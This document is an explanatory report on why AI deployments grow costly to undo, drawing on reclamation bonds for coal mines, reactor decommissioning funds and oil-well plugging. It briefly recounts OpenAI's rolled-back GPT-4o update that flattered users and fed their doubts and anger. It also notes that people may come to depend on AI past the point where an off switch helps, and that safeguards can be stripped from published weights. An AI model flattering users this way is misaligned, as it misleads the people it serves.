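# Why AI deployments get costlier to undo, and how to plan and pay for reversal: lessons from mines, reactors and oil wells

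## What it means to undo a deployment, and why mines, reactors and wells are the comparison

Undoing an AI deployment means taking an artificial intelligence (AI) system out of use after an organisation has come to rely on it. The reason may be a fault in the system, a change in the law, a dispute with the supplier or a better product. Coal mines, nuclear reactors and oil wells also cost money to take out of service, and governments have spent decades making the operators set that money aside, with mixed success. How much of that experience applies to AI is an open question.

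Stopping an AI model can take seconds, but removing it from an organisation can take months. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts the output of models running on the company's research computers within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. In February 2026 the US defence secretary set a six-month period for handing the work of Anthropic's model Claude to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's tools only in October, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

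The months are spent on everything around the model. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that most rules for AI treat withdrawal as a technical shutdown and so miss what stays behind: procedures that still rely on the system's output, records that still contain its classifications, and staff who have lost the skill to do the task themselves. The argument is conceptual and gives no cost estimates, and evidence is scarce. Amazon gave up an experimental recruiting tool that marked down women's applications, but Frimpong found no verified account of how years of exposure to its scores affected the company's later hiring. Still, the distinction between stopping and removing is useful, and "removal" here means taking a system out of use and restoring what its users need to work without it. An organisation can have a working off switch and be afraid to use it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*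 (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a paper on catastrophic risk, lists human dependence among the reasons an off switch may not be enough.

### The parties, and four kinds of reversal

The developer makes the AI model. A cloud host, which may be the same company, runs it on its computers. The deployer, such as a hospital, bank or ministry, uses the model in its own work or product. Often another firm sells the deployer a product that already contains the model. The people affected are the patients or applicants the system helps make decisions about, and they usually have no contract with the developer or the host.

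Switching off an AI system does not compensate the people it harmed, who are easy to forget once it is gone. From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag applications for childcare benefit as possible fraud. The authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families and often made them repay tens of thousands of euros. According to Frimpong, government reports in 2021 showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

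People use "reversal" for at least four operations. The narrowest is a version rollback, in which the developer returns to an earlier version of the same system. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company completed the release on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Users had little to rebuild, since they had been working with the older version the week before.

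Loss of access is different because somebody else chooses the date. The deployer loses the service when the developer retires a model, the host fails, a contract lapses or a government bans the product. Developers have their own reasons to prepare to withdraw a model. *Deployment corrections* (2023), an incident-response framework for the most capable models, sets out contingency plans for cases where the checks before release have fallen short. Such a plan can end the danger from a model but leave every deployer with a gap in its operations.

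Removing a system from an organisation's work means filling that hole. Staff have to find each task that the model feeds, replace the model there (with another model, older software or people), correct the records and relearn what they have forgotten. To judge whether the job is complete, Frimpong asks whether staff could do the task competently today without the system, whether the procedure still relies on the system's outputs, and whether current records still hold classifications that it produced. A deployer may remove a system by choice or because it has lost access.

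Finally, a host can dismantle a data centre, including its buildings, chips, cooling plant and power connections. This is physically the closest to closing a mine, but it has little to do with how much customers depend on a model. A host can move every customer elsewhere before dismantling the building, and a deployer can spend a year removing a model that keeps running there for other customers. This report is mainly about removing AI from an organisation's work. It covers rollback, loss of access and dismantling where they cause such a removal or add to its cost.

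### How a coal mine, a reactor and an oil well end

Under a 1977 federal law, a company that wants to mine coal in the US must first get a permit that contains a plan for reclamation, which means restoring the mined land to a condition set by law or permit. The Congressional Research Service's *Reclamation of Coal Mining Operations* describes that condition as land able to support the uses it could support before mining. After the regulator approves the application, but before it issues the permit, the applicant must file a bond payable to the regulator (eCFR, *Requirement to file a bond*). Mining may then last for decades. When it stops, the operator fills and reshapes the pit and replants the surface, and the regulator releases the bond as the work passes inspection. If the operator cannot complete the plan, it forfeits the bond, and the regulator uses the money to do the work. Many mines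 stop producing coal without moving on to reclamation. *Shuttered Coal Mines Pose Severe Risks to Health and Safety*, from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, covers more than 5,200 permits as of 2025. Fewer than half had produced coal in the past 20 years or more, yet only 35% were in reclamation, a category that includes both finished work and work still under way.

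Nuclear reactors take longer to retire. Decommissioning one means taking it permanently out of service and making its site safe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires owners to show, while the reactor is still operating, that they will have the money to do this. Most owners pay into a trust fund reserved for decommissioning, and where a state regulates electricity prices, customers supply much of that money through their bills. After the final shutdown, the owner unloads the fuel, then either dismantles the plant promptly or monitors it for decades while the radioactivity decays. The commission normally allows 60 years from shutdown to completion, and it terminates the licence once the remaining radioactivity meets its limits. The owner must cover any shortfall in the fund. The sum the commission requires also excludes some costs, notably storing spent fuel and demolishing buildings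 that were never radioactive.

An oil or gas operator on US federal land leases the site from the Bureau of Land Management and must provide a bond before drilling. When production ends, the operator has to plug the well, remove the equipment, and reshape and replant the ground. *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2025), from the spending watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, explains that the bureau returns the bond if the operator does this work. If the operator has gone bankrupt or dissolved, the bureau spends the bond on the work, with taxpayers covering the rest. An unplugged well is called orphaned if it has no solvent owner whom a regulator could compel to plug it.

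A bond can leave nearly all of the cost uncovered. The bureau put the average cost of plugging a well and restoring its surface at $71,000, while the average bond in 2019 was $2,122 per well, or about 3% of that. Taxpayers for Common Sense applied both figures to the 89,350 producing wells on federal land at the end of the 2023 fiscal year and calculated that bonds left $6.15 billion uncovered. At average cost, the public would have had to pay that much for those wells only if every operator had walked away. In June 2024 the bureau introduced much higher minimum bonds.

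### Income first, removal last

In all three industries, the removal cost, meaning everything that anyone spends to reach the agreed end state, comes after the income. By the time it falls due, the mine or well has stopped earning, so the owner must pay from savings or another business for work that will bring in nothing. This makes delay attractive. GAO warns that the longer land goes unreclaimed, the more likely the operator is to delay further or declare bankruptcy before finishing. Oil and gas also go through booms and busts in which companies regularly fail.

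A firm is "judgment-proof" if its assets are too small to pay for the harm or cleanup it owes, because a court can collect only what the firm has. Suppose a company has $5 million in assets and faces a $20 million cleanup. Its owners can lose at most $5 million, and would lose the same if the cleanup cost $200 million, so they have little reason to spend money today on making it cheaper. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell models accidents and shows that such a firm takes too little care and goes into risky business too readily, since part of the expected harm will fall on others. The firm also has a weak motive to buy full insurance, because the premium would partly cover losses it would never have to bear.

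Removal is easier to foresee than an accident because the operator of a well knows from the start that somebody will have to plug it. Only the date and the price are uncertain. The simple answer for lawmakers is to collect the money, or a solid promise of it, while the operator still has an income.

### Three gaps that look alike

Money can run out before the work is finished because the cost was underestimated, which is the explanation people tend to give. It can also run out because the true cost has grown since the estimate, or because somebody secured too little money, whatever the estimate was.

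An invented example shows all three. An insurance company brings in an AI model to assess claims for a public health scheme. Its planners estimate that removing the model would cost $2.0 million, mainly for replacement software and engineers' time. They overlook the retraining of claims staff, which brings the true cost at the time to $2.6 million. Five years later, the model also writes letters to patients and checks for fraud, and most of the people who once assessed claims by hand have left. Removing it would now cost $6.0 million. The scheme required the insurer to put $1.5 million into a locked account at the start, and nobody has revised that amount.

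| Gap | Calculation | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| The first estimate was too low | 2.6 − 2.0 | 0.6 |
| The true cost grew | 6.0 − 2.6 | 3.4 |
| The account held less than even the estimate | 2.0 − 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Funding shortfall | 6.0 − 1.5 | 4.5 |

The funding shortfall is the gap between the removal cost and the money secured for it. Here it equals the sum of the three other figures because the scheme never topped up the account. If the scheme had insisted on $6.0 million, there would have been no shortfall, but the planners' mistake and the growth in cost would have been just as large. The remedies also differ. A better list of what has to be removed would have included the missing $0.6 million, yearly estimates would have shown the $3.4 million increase, and the scheme could have avoided the $0.5 million gap just by asking for the full amount. If the insurer is solvent when the time comes,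 it pays the $4.5 million. Otherwise, the scheme or patients bear the shortfall.

The boundary between the first gap and the second depends on what the estimate was for. The planners were estimating what removal would cost on the day they wrote. If they had been forecasting the cost five years later, the whole $4.0 million would be forecasting error.

Oil wells on federal land show how the cost of reversal can grow and how the money set aside for it can fall short. Taxpayers for Common Sense reports that the typical well was about 3,700 feet deep in 1950 and more than 6,000 feet deep in 2008. Deeper wells generally cost more to plug, so the true cost rose. The minimum bond for a single lease stayed at $10,000 from 1960 until 2024, by which time it would have needed to be $105,710 just to keep up with inflation. The bond could therefore become inadequate even if the original cost estimate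 was correct.

### Two meanings of "assurance"

In mining and energy law, financial assurance is money or a guarantee, fixed in advance, that pays for removal if the operator does not. OSMRE's *Reclamation Bonds*, from the federal office that oversees coal mine regulation, describes the purpose of the coal bond as ensuring that the regulator has enough money to reclaim the site if the permit holder fails to complete the reclamation plan.

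In AI policy, "assurance" usually means technical assurance, which is evidence, such as an auditor's report or test results, that a system or the plan for removing it works as claimed. Frimpong's proposed protocol for withdrawing an AI system is concerned with this kind of assurance. It has thirteen steps, none of which involves setting money aside in advance. For each step, it lists documents that an auditor could ask to see, such as a comparison of working procedures before and after withdrawal or a record of which staff can do which tasks.

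A deployer can have either kind of assurance without the other. A bank guarantee for the full removal cost doesn't prove that the old procedure still works. Staff may rehearse a fallback every quarter, but that won't pay for replacement software if the deployer is bankrupt. If a rule requires "assurance" without defining it, deployers could submit test reports when the drafters expected a bond.

Whether AI needs financial assurance depends partly on who would otherwise pay. An abandoned well harms its neighbours, while a company that cannot remove an AI model may hurt mostly itself and so have its own reasons to prepare, although the Dutch families show that other people can be hurt too. In mining, the firm that might fail is also the one that owes the cleanup. If an AI developer fails, the work may fall to its customers, and it is unclear which of them should have posted a bond. The cost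 also need not rise with time as it did for oil wells, since software leaves no pit behind and a substitute may get cheaper every year.

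## Deciding what counts as undone and listing what must be removed

A removal cost is the cost of reaching an agreed end state, so a planner has to choose the end state before estimating the cost. In the invented example, if the insurer only needs its AI model to stop running, removal costs almost nothing. If claims staff must also work as accurately as they did before the model arrived, the insurer has to hire and train people. It may also have to find and pay every patient whose claim the model wrongly refused, and it can't estimate that cost without first sampling old claims.

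Mining regulators decide what a restored site must look like before they estimate the cost of restoring it. The National Research Council's *Hardrock Mining on Federal Lands* (1999) describes how they set the amount of a bond by adding up the costs of equipment hire, fuel, labour, demolition and seed. The cost of seed depends on how much plant cover the law requires. Inspectors also need a defined end state to judge whether the bond can be released.

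### What the law demands of a mine, a reactor site and a well

The eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations, defines the end state for land mined for coal in detail. The operator must grade the land back to roughly its original contour, remove the cliffs and waste heaps, and establish a permanent plant cover at least as extensive as the natural vegetation. The regulator chooses and publishes the vegetation standards and the sampling method. The standards must reflect unmined land in the same area, and the new vegetation passes if it reaches 90% of them.

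Even after the vegetation passes once, the operator normally stays responsible for it until at least five full years, or ten in dry areas, after the last year of extra seeding, fertilising or irrigation, so a field that stays green because somebody keeps watering it doesn't qualify.

The land may end up with better uses than it had before, and the coal rule defines which earlier use is the baseline. If an earlier company mined the land and left it unreclaimed, the baseline is the use before any mining. If the old damage rules that out, the operator must aim for the best use still achievable. An agency removing its second AI system would also have to choose a baseline, either the standard its staff reached with the first system or the one they reached by hand.

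For reactors, eCFR's *Radiological Criteria for License Termination* sets a legal limit of 25 millirem a year above natural background on the radiation dose from radioactivity left behind. The limit applies to the average member of the group likely to receive the most exposure, in whichever of the next thousand years has the highest dose.

An owner can leave more radioactivity in place if legally enforceable limits on how people use the site keep the dose within 25 millirem. The owner must also show that the dose would stay below 100 millirem, or 500 in exceptional cases, if those controls lapsed, and must provide money for somebody else to maintain the controls. After the licence ends, the commission can order more cleanup only if new information shows that the site did not meet the criteria and could seriously threaten public health and safety.

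Owners must also reduce the dose below the limit as far as is "reasonably achievable", so deciding when the cleanup is finished is partly a matter of judgement. In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed deleting that phrase from its rules. The lawyers Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026) report in *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework* that the industry's main complaint was that "reasonable" is subjective. The proposal would also add an explicit cost-benefit option for owners who want to restrict a site's use. Existing dose limits for workers and the public would stay, according to the NRC (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the commission expected to finalise the rule within months. A rule change like this can alter the cost of removal long after the first estimate, even if nothing at the site has changed.

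An oil or gas well has a required end state both underground and on the surface. The federal rule for newly drilled wells that turn out dry or unproductive, republished on CustomsMobile as *Drilling abandonment*, requires the operator to protect every formation that holds usable water, oil or gas. For the surface, the Bureau of Land Management defines reclamation as restoring land to a condition "equal to or closely approximating" the original, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Under the terms of a federal well form in the files of the New Mexico Oil Conservation Division, operators may file the final abandonment notice only after they have finished all the work, including reclamation, so plugging the well is not enough.

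Some sites never reach an end state because polluted water keeps seeping out and needs continual treatment. OSMRE policy says regulators should refuse a coal permit if forecasts show that water will need treatment with no defined end point, but permitted mines still develop leaks that nobody predicted. For hardrock mines, the National Research Council describes trust funds that pay for treatment indefinitely and are never returned to the company.

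Standards for removing AI could borrow from both coal mines and reactors. The coal test of capability makes sense for the work itself: staff or a replacement system should be able to do the job to a stated standard, even if the procedure is completely different from the old one. A reactor-style limit on what remains is more realistic for records, since nobody can promise that ten years of files hold no trace of a model's output. A coal inspector can compare the site with unmined land nearby, but a deployer rarely has an equivalent, so it has to measure its own speed and error rates before the model goes in.

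### Returning the money in stages

The work needed to reach the required end state for a coal mine can be split into stages that an inspector can check separately, so the regulator can return the bond in stages. The federal schedule in the eCFR lets the regulator release 60% once the operator has filled and regraded the land and controlled its drainage. The regulator can release more when plants have taken hold, but it must keep enough to pay a third party to replant if the plants fail. It returns the rest when the responsibility period is over and the land meets every requirement.

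States can release bond money more slowly than the federal schedule allows. *North Dakota's Bond Release Verification Requirements* (Welch, 2021) describes a programme that releases 40% of the bond after grading and another 20% only after the operator has spread the topsoil. On a $10 million bond, the operator would get back $4 million after grading, compared with up to $6 million under the federal schedule. The difference matters because an operator that has recovered most of its money has less reason to finish the work.

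Before any release, the operator must advertise its application in a local newspaper for four weeks and write to adjoining landowners and water companies. Anyone with a legal interest that the release might harm can object and ask for a public hearing.

The health scheme in the invented example could likewise release the money in the insurer's locked account in stages. It might release a first portion once the replacement was handling every claim with the model disconnected, and a second once staff had corrected the records and reopened doubtful refusals. It would release the rest after accuracy had held up for a year, because a claims department can get through a bad month by working overtime. Patients would have the right to object at each stage.

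### AI rules define stopping

The European Union's AI Act defines ways to halt a system, but its definitions don't cover the condition in which organisations that were using it should end up. In the text adopted in 2024, "withdrawal" means any measure intended to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, so deployers that already have the system can carry on using it. "Recall" means a measure intended to return the system to its provider (the company that develops it, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name), take it out of service or disable it for deployers. Disabling the insurer's model would meet that definition even if none of the insurer's remaining staff could assess a claim.

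The AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary guidelines from 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), deals with the aftermath a little more directly. It calls for procedures to decommission and phase out AI systems safely, without raising risks or making the organisation less trustworthy. It also calls for an inventory of AI systems and clear responsibility for deactivating any that do not perform as intended. However, it has no measure that an organisation could use to tell when decommissioning is complete.

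### Six kinds of residue, and two cases

Frimpong comes closer to defining an end state by classifying what a withdrawn system leaves behind, which the paper calls "AI debris". The paper distinguishes six kinds of debris and gives a test question for each. The last two columns of the table summarise Frimpong's evidence from the Dutch childcare benefits system and Amazon's recruiting tool.

| Residue | Test | Dutch system | Amazon tool |
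|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can staff still do the task unaided? | None | Inferred |
| Procedural | Does the procedure still assume the system's output? | None | Inferred |
| Data | Do records still hold its classifications? | None | None |
| Accountability | Can the institution name who is responsible for repairs? | Slow compensation | No public review |
| Equity | Do identifiable people still bear the harm? | Debt, bankruptcy, broken-up families | Inferred |
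| Legitimacy | Do outsiders distrust the institution, even if it never harmed them? | Cabinet resigned | None |

The evidence of harm in the Dutch case is strong. The algorithm treated dual nationality as a risk factor and disproportionately flagged families with a migration background. Frimpong cites a parliamentary inquiry and Amnesty International for what followed, including more than 1,600 cases in which youth-protection services took children from their homes. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

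It is harder to say how much of this the algorithm caused, because the inquiry condemned the tax authority's conduct more broadly. Late compensation also doesn't settle the paper's question about accountability, since an office with a named head can still pay slowly.

Amazon developed its tool between 2014 and 2017 to rate applicants from one to five stars. The tool learned to penalise the word "women's" from a decade of hiring decisions that mostly favoured men. Recruiters saw its recommendations but did not rely on them alone. A reduced version reportedly stayed in limited use into 2018, so it is unclear when the withdrawal was complete. Nobody independently audited the tool, and Frimpong acknowledges that any lasting effect on recruiters is an inference.

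Neither case documents lost skills, leftover procedures or contaminated records, which are probably a large part of what a deployer would have to pay for. A planner can use the six kinds as a list of places to look for residue, but not to estimate how much to expect.

Frimpong's thirteen-step checklist covers the withdrawal itself. The organisation first records what triggered the withdrawal and who authorised it. It preserves the system's outputs and decision logs, documents what people actually used it for, and reviews incidents and near misses. Then it audits the data, procedures, staff skills, and effects on public trust and the people harmed. It sets up a route for appeals and compensation and names an officer responsible for the remaining risk. Finally, it carries out the repairs, explains them publicly and archives the lessons.

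The checklist's weakness is that it sets no level that staff must reach, whereas coal inspectors have a 90% threshold. An auditor could confirm only that a skills assessment exists. Organisations also have a reason to avoid the checklist, Frimpong acknowledges, because an honest incident review produces evidence that others can use against them. Frimpong expects adoption to depend on pressure from large customers or regulators, together with some legal protection for candid reporting.

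### The inventory

Much of the evidence on that checklist, such as the decision log, has to be recorded before anyone decides to withdraw the system. Since 1997, the eCFR criteria have required applicants for many US nuclear licences to describe how the facility's design will make decommissioning easier. A deployer can similarly start an inventory when it installs an AI system and update it whenever someone gives the model a new task. With such an inventory, the insurer's planners would have noticed when the model began writing letters.

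| Item | What to record | When it counts as undone |
|---|---|---|
| Integrations | Every program, form and scheduled job that feeds the model or uses its output | Each one works with the replacement or is out of use |
| Data written by the model | Scores, labels and summaries, with the date and model version | Staff have corrected, confirmed or clearly marked them |
| Decisions to reopen | Whom each decision affected, and how far the output influenced it | Those people have had notice, a review and any payment due |
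| Staff roles changed | Tasks that people stopped doing, posts cut, and who can still do the work | Staff reach the agreed accuracy without the model |
| Contracts | Notice periods, terms for returning data, and products that contain the model | Supplier has returned or deleted the data, and no hidden use remains |
| Fallback procedures | The alternative procedure, its capacity and the date of the last rehearsal | It has carried the full workload for the agreed period |

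Data and decisions are the hardest parts of the list to fill in later. It is easy to mark a summary as the model's work when the software saves it. Five years later, an unmarked summary may look just like one a nurse typed, and other organisations may have copies. Reopening every decision may be impractical, so the deployer needs a rule for choosing which ones to review. It could start with cases in which the model's output counted against someone and staff followed it.

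The contracts row should cover models inside other companies' products. A hospital might end its contract with a developer and still use the same model through its appointment software.

### Undoing what an agent did

AI agents are systems that plan and carry out actions themselves, such as buying goods or editing records. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes "rollbacks", mechanisms for voiding or undoing those actions. Rolling back a model is a separate operation that restores an earlier version. When OpenAI replaced a flattering version of GPT-4o with an earlier one, this did not reverse what users had done on the flattering version's advice.

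One of their examples is a company whose agents change employees' pay. The simplest way to make such a change reversible is to save the old value in a log before the agent writes a new one. If an agent wrongly cuts 40 salaries on Monday and the company notices on Tuesday, it can restore all 40 from the log. The company could also delay each pay change by a day, so that a manager can cancel it before it takes effect.

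Once Friday's payroll has gone out, the company has to restore the figures and also make a second payment to correct the first. That payment won't cancel the late fee of an employee who missed the rent. If a manager gave one of the 40 a rise on Tuesday morning, restoring the earlier figure would erase it, so the log has to show later changes as well as the agent's own.

Chan and colleagues expect rollbacks to be useful even if few organisations adopt them. That seems right for a company's internal records. But reversing a purchase or a bank transfer requires the other party's agreement or rules that compel it, and no mechanism can make a stranger forget a confidential email. Chan and colleagues also treat when to undo a decision as a separate question. Somebody still has to notice the mistake and have the authority to act.

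### What no inventory can recover

Compensation cannot give a family back the years its children spent elsewhere. If an organisation overwrote its original records and kept no copy, it cannot reconstruct them from the model's summaries. Staff can retrain, but someone who understood an undocumented procedure may have left for good.

A developer loses control most completely when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training and needs in order to run. While the weights stay on its own servers, the developer can cut off every user. After publication, anyone with suitable computers can keep a copy, run it and modify it, including to strip out safeguards. The developer can delete its own files and ask websites to take down theirs, but it cannot find or disable the copies on private machines, even if researchers later discover that the model is dangerous. A legal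 recall would reach only the users the authorities could identify.

The owner of a restricted reactor site has to meet a dose limit that assumes every control has failed. The rule suggests working out before publication how much harm would follow if every control failed. The comparison is limited, though, because a reactor site stays in one place and has a custodian with money to look after it, while nobody has that job for a file on thousands of computers.

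Published weights can make removal easier for a deployer to manage. A hospital with its own copy can keep the model running while it retrains staff, even if the developer goes out of business. The hospital will need people who can maintain that copy, and the inventory should list them.

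## Estimating the cost of removal, and why first estimates fall short

An inventory lists the work a removal involves, and an estimate puts a price on it. A regulator can apply one formula to every facility of the same type. An operator can price each task at its own site or look up the final cost of similar jobs. The nuclear industry has used all of these methods for decades. Its published estimates have shifted by tens of billions of pounds, partly because some work proved harder than planners had assumed and partly because an interest rate changed.

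### One formula for every reactor

The NRC sets a minimum sum that the owner of each US power reactor must plan to have for decommissioning. As Short and Toyooka explain in *Report on Waste Burial Charges*, the calculation takes a base cost in 1986 dollars and multiplies it by the rise in prices since then:

minimum = base cost × (0.65L + 0.13E + 0.22B)

L is the current price of labour, materials and services divided by their price in January 1986. E is the same ratio for energy and waste transport, and B is the ratio for burying low-level radioactive waste, such as contaminated pipes and concrete. Each weight is that category's share of the cost in 1986.

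The base cost depends on the type of reactor and on P, its heat output in megawatts. A boiling-water reactor sends steam from the core straight to the turbine, which contaminates more equipment. Its base cost is 104 + 0.009P million dollars. A pressurised-water reactor keeps the core's water in a separate loop, and its base cost is 75 + 0.0088P million dollars. At 3,400 megawatts and above, the base cost is fixed at $135 million for boiling-water reactors and $105 million for pressurised-water reactors.

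One of Short and Toyooka's examples is a 3,400-megawatt boiling-water reactor in the Midwest, in 2024 prices. The amounts below are rounded.

| Category | 1986 cost, $ million | Price multiple | 2024 cost, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour, materials and services | 88 | 3.34 | 293 |
| Energy and waste transport | 18 | 3.44 | 60 |
| Waste burial | 30 | 11.66 | 346 |
| Total | 135 | 5.18 | 700 |

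Burial has risen from 22% of the cost to almost half. US states share disposal sites through regional agreements, but most reactors are in states without access to a regional site. With the same wages and energy prices, the minimum for this reactor would be $532 million if it could bury all its waste in Texas at the rate for that region's members, and $1.38 billion if it had to bury it all in South Carolina.

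The formula does not account for a site's history, so two reactors of the same type and size in the same region get the same minimum even if one has leaked into the ground for years. Besides spent fuel and uncontaminated buildings, the formula excludes waste from normal operation that an owner has had to store on site because there was nowhere to send it. The engineering studies behind the formula date from the late 1970s and early 1980s.

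It can also overestimate. The weights assume that owners will bury as much waste as the 1986 plans called for, but a twelvefold rise in price gives them good reason to bury less. The NRC plans to study cheaper disposal for very lightly contaminated material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2025) has issued Short and Toyooka's draft in final form. The old weights are still in force in a separate set of NRC rules, current in May 2026, which also provides for a site-specific factor.

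Owners may submit their own estimate of the whole job if it is at least as high as the formula's result. In 2023, the owners of only four of the 93 operating reactors did so.

### Pricing the tasks at one site

Britain made plutonium for weapons at Sellafield, in north-west England, and later reprocessed spent fuel from power stations there. The site belongs to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body responsible for the country's early nuclear sites. The authority estimates the cost of the cleanup by adding up the planned costs of retrieving waste, treating and storing it, demolishing the buildings and running the site in the meantime. For each task, planners have to assume how much material there is, how staff will treat it and how long that will take.

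The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority grades its cost estimates from A to D by how certain they are, according to its report *The Nuclear Provision*. The actual cost of a class D item could be anything from half the estimate to four times as much. Work that is decades away and depends on technology nobody has developed yet tends towards class D. The authority is more confident about what the work will involve over the next 20 years, but only about a third of its expected spending falls in that period.

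A site estimate can include a leaking silo that a formula would miss, but only if somebody knows about the leak. Sellafield's oldest buildings were built in a hurry early in the Cold War, with no plans for taking them down. Record-keeping was poor, according to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Nuclear Provision* (2019), so staff have had to find out what is in a building before estimating the cost of removing it. The estimate for emptying one waste silo rose from £387 million in March 2012 to £729 million in September 2013, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Sellafield clean up report*.

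Even an estimate with a generous allowance can be too low. Sellafield needs a laboratory to analyse its waste, and the present one is over 70 years old. In 2019 officials approved a plan to convert another building for between £486 million and £1 billion, a range that already allowed for optimism. The UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, reported in *Decommissioning Sellafield* (2024) that both buildings had turned out to be in much worse condition than expected. The estimate rose to between £1.5 billion and £1.8 billion, and managers paused the project in early 2024 after spending about £265 million. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority has since recorded a £127 million loss on work that it cannot use under its new approach (*Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26*, 2026).

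Planners can also overestimate savings. The authority had been subtracting expected efficiency gains from Sellafield's future costs, and in 2023-24 it cut its estimate of those gains by £9.1 billion.

### The same cleanup at four discount rates

In December 2003 a minister put the cost of Britain's public-sector nuclear liabilities at around £48 billion (Hansard, 2003). By 2008 the estimate for the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's sites had reached £61 billion, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Thirty-Eighth Report*. The National Audit Office found that the estimate for Sellafield alone rose from £47 billion in March 2009 to £67 billion in March 2012, partly because a better plan had replaced an unrealistic one.

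The 2008, 2009 and 2012 figures are undiscounted, meaning they simply add up future spending. The authority's accounts must also give a discounted figure, which converts each future payment into its value today. At a yearly discount rate r, a cost C due in n years has a present value of C ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ.

The UK Treasury sets the discount rate from the government's cost of borrowing and expected inflation. When the government could borrow at less than inflation, the rate after inflation was negative, so a pound spent next century counted as more than a pound today. In December 2015, the Treasury set a negative rate for spending more than ten years away for the first time, according to World Nuclear News' *UK's nuclear clean-up cost estimate dips to $154 billion*.

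The last column of the table applies the formula to an imaginary bill of £1 billion due in 100 years, holding the rate shown constant throughout. The other amounts, in billions of pounds, come from the authority's accounts and are not adjusted to a common price year.

| End of March | Sellafield, undiscounted | All sites, undiscounted | All sites, discounted | Long-run rate after inflation | £1 billion due in 100 years |
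|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 91.4 | 121.0 | 234.1 | −1.56% | £4.82 billion |
| 2019 | 94.0 | 124.3 | 130.7 | −0.11% | £1.12 billion |
| 2025 | 151.2 | 222.2 | 112.2 | 2.55% | £81 million |
| 2026 | 190.7 | 271.7 | 114.5 | 3.07% | £49 million |

The undiscounted cost more than doubled between 2018 and 2026, while the discounted cost halved. The hypothetical bill stayed the same, but its present value fell by a factor of about 100.

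Most of the fall in the discounted cost came in a single year. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *The Nuclear Provision* (2018/19 edition) reports that new discount rates cut the total by £107.7 billion, although the undiscounted cost rose slightly. The year before, new rates had added £66.0 billion. The planned work had hardly changed, but a newspaper reader could have concluded that the cleanup had become much more expensive and then much cheaper.

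In 2025-26, higher discount rates hid an increase in the estimated cost. Changes in the plans added £11.0 billion to the discounted total, and the higher rates removed £10.1 billion. Once inflation and the year's spending are also counted, the discounted total rose by only 2%, while the undiscounted total rose by 22%.

Discounting can make an expensive delay look like a saving. Nuclear Restoration Services, the subsidiary that looks after Britain's first-generation Magnox power stations, now expects to finish clearing its sites in 2130 instead of 2110, because it has assumed less funding in the early years. The extra 20 years of security, maintenance and support staff helped to raise the undiscounted cost by £5.9 billion, but the discounted cost fell by £0.5 billion because some of the work moved further into the future.

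A discounted figure helps in deciding how much to invest now, as long as the money is actually invested and earns the assumed return. It is a poor guide to whether the job has grown. The National Audit Office uses undiscounted figures for Sellafield because changes in the Treasury's discount rates have had such a large effect on the discounted ones. The Public Accounts Committee's *Forty-Third Report* points out that government departments have added to the confusion by quoting nuclear liabilities at different rates.

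Inflation has to be separated from real growth in an estimate. Sellafield's undiscounted estimate rose 45%, from £94 billion in March 2019 to £136 billion in March 2024. The National Audit Office calculates that the increase was £21.4 billion, or 18.8%, in constant 2023-24 prices. That is still a large increase, given that the site spent billions of pounds on cleanup over those five years and the estimate excludes finished work.

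### Estimates that were supposed to peak

Officials have long expected estimates of nuclear cleanup costs to rise while planners learn what the work involves, then fall as planners find cheaper ways to do it. In 2019 the authority predicted this pattern for Sellafield, citing the Magnox stations and some former research sites, where the work was better understood and estimates were falling by billions of pounds.

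Learning sometimes cuts costs. Sellafield's staff have found that they can safely pack more of one silo's waste into each box. They expect to need about 1,500 fewer boxes and to finish emptying the silo around three and a half years sooner, which could save around £1 billion.

However, Sellafield's undiscounted estimate has roughly doubled since the 2019 prediction, before adjusting for inflation. The authority now expects the site's cleanup to end in 2145, 25 years later than it previously assumed. Retrieving waste from the oldest ponds and silos is going more slowly than planned, and every extra year adds the cost of guards, maintenance and support staff. The authority has also added £7.7 billion for the site's electrical network.

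The biggest recent increases in Sellafield's cost estimate came in 2021-22 and 2025-26, when planners reviewed the whole plan in detail. An estimate that stays the same for several years may therefore only mean that nobody has reviewed it in detail.

The expected fall in costs at the simpler sites hasn't lasted either. Nuclear Restoration Services had to raise its estimate, even though its reactors are well understood, because it had wrongly assumed that government funding would arrive on time.

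### Learning from finished jobs

An estimator can also ignore the details of the job and look at how much similar jobs overran. If finished projects typically cost 30% more than their estimates, the next one probably will too, even if its managers expect otherwise. This method accounts for problems that nobody thought to list. The authority used a version of it in 2025-26, when it repriced future work at Sellafield to match what similar work had recently cost.

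The difficulty is finding enough similar jobs. Sellafield has no close equivalent, and unfinished projects make poor comparisons because their costs can still rise. The National Audit Office's *The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority* (2018) reported an expected overspend of up to £913 million at Sellafield. By 2024, the four major projects that had been in progress in 2018 were expected to cost a further £1.15 billion. Most of the newer projects were keeping to their business cases, but they still had years to run.

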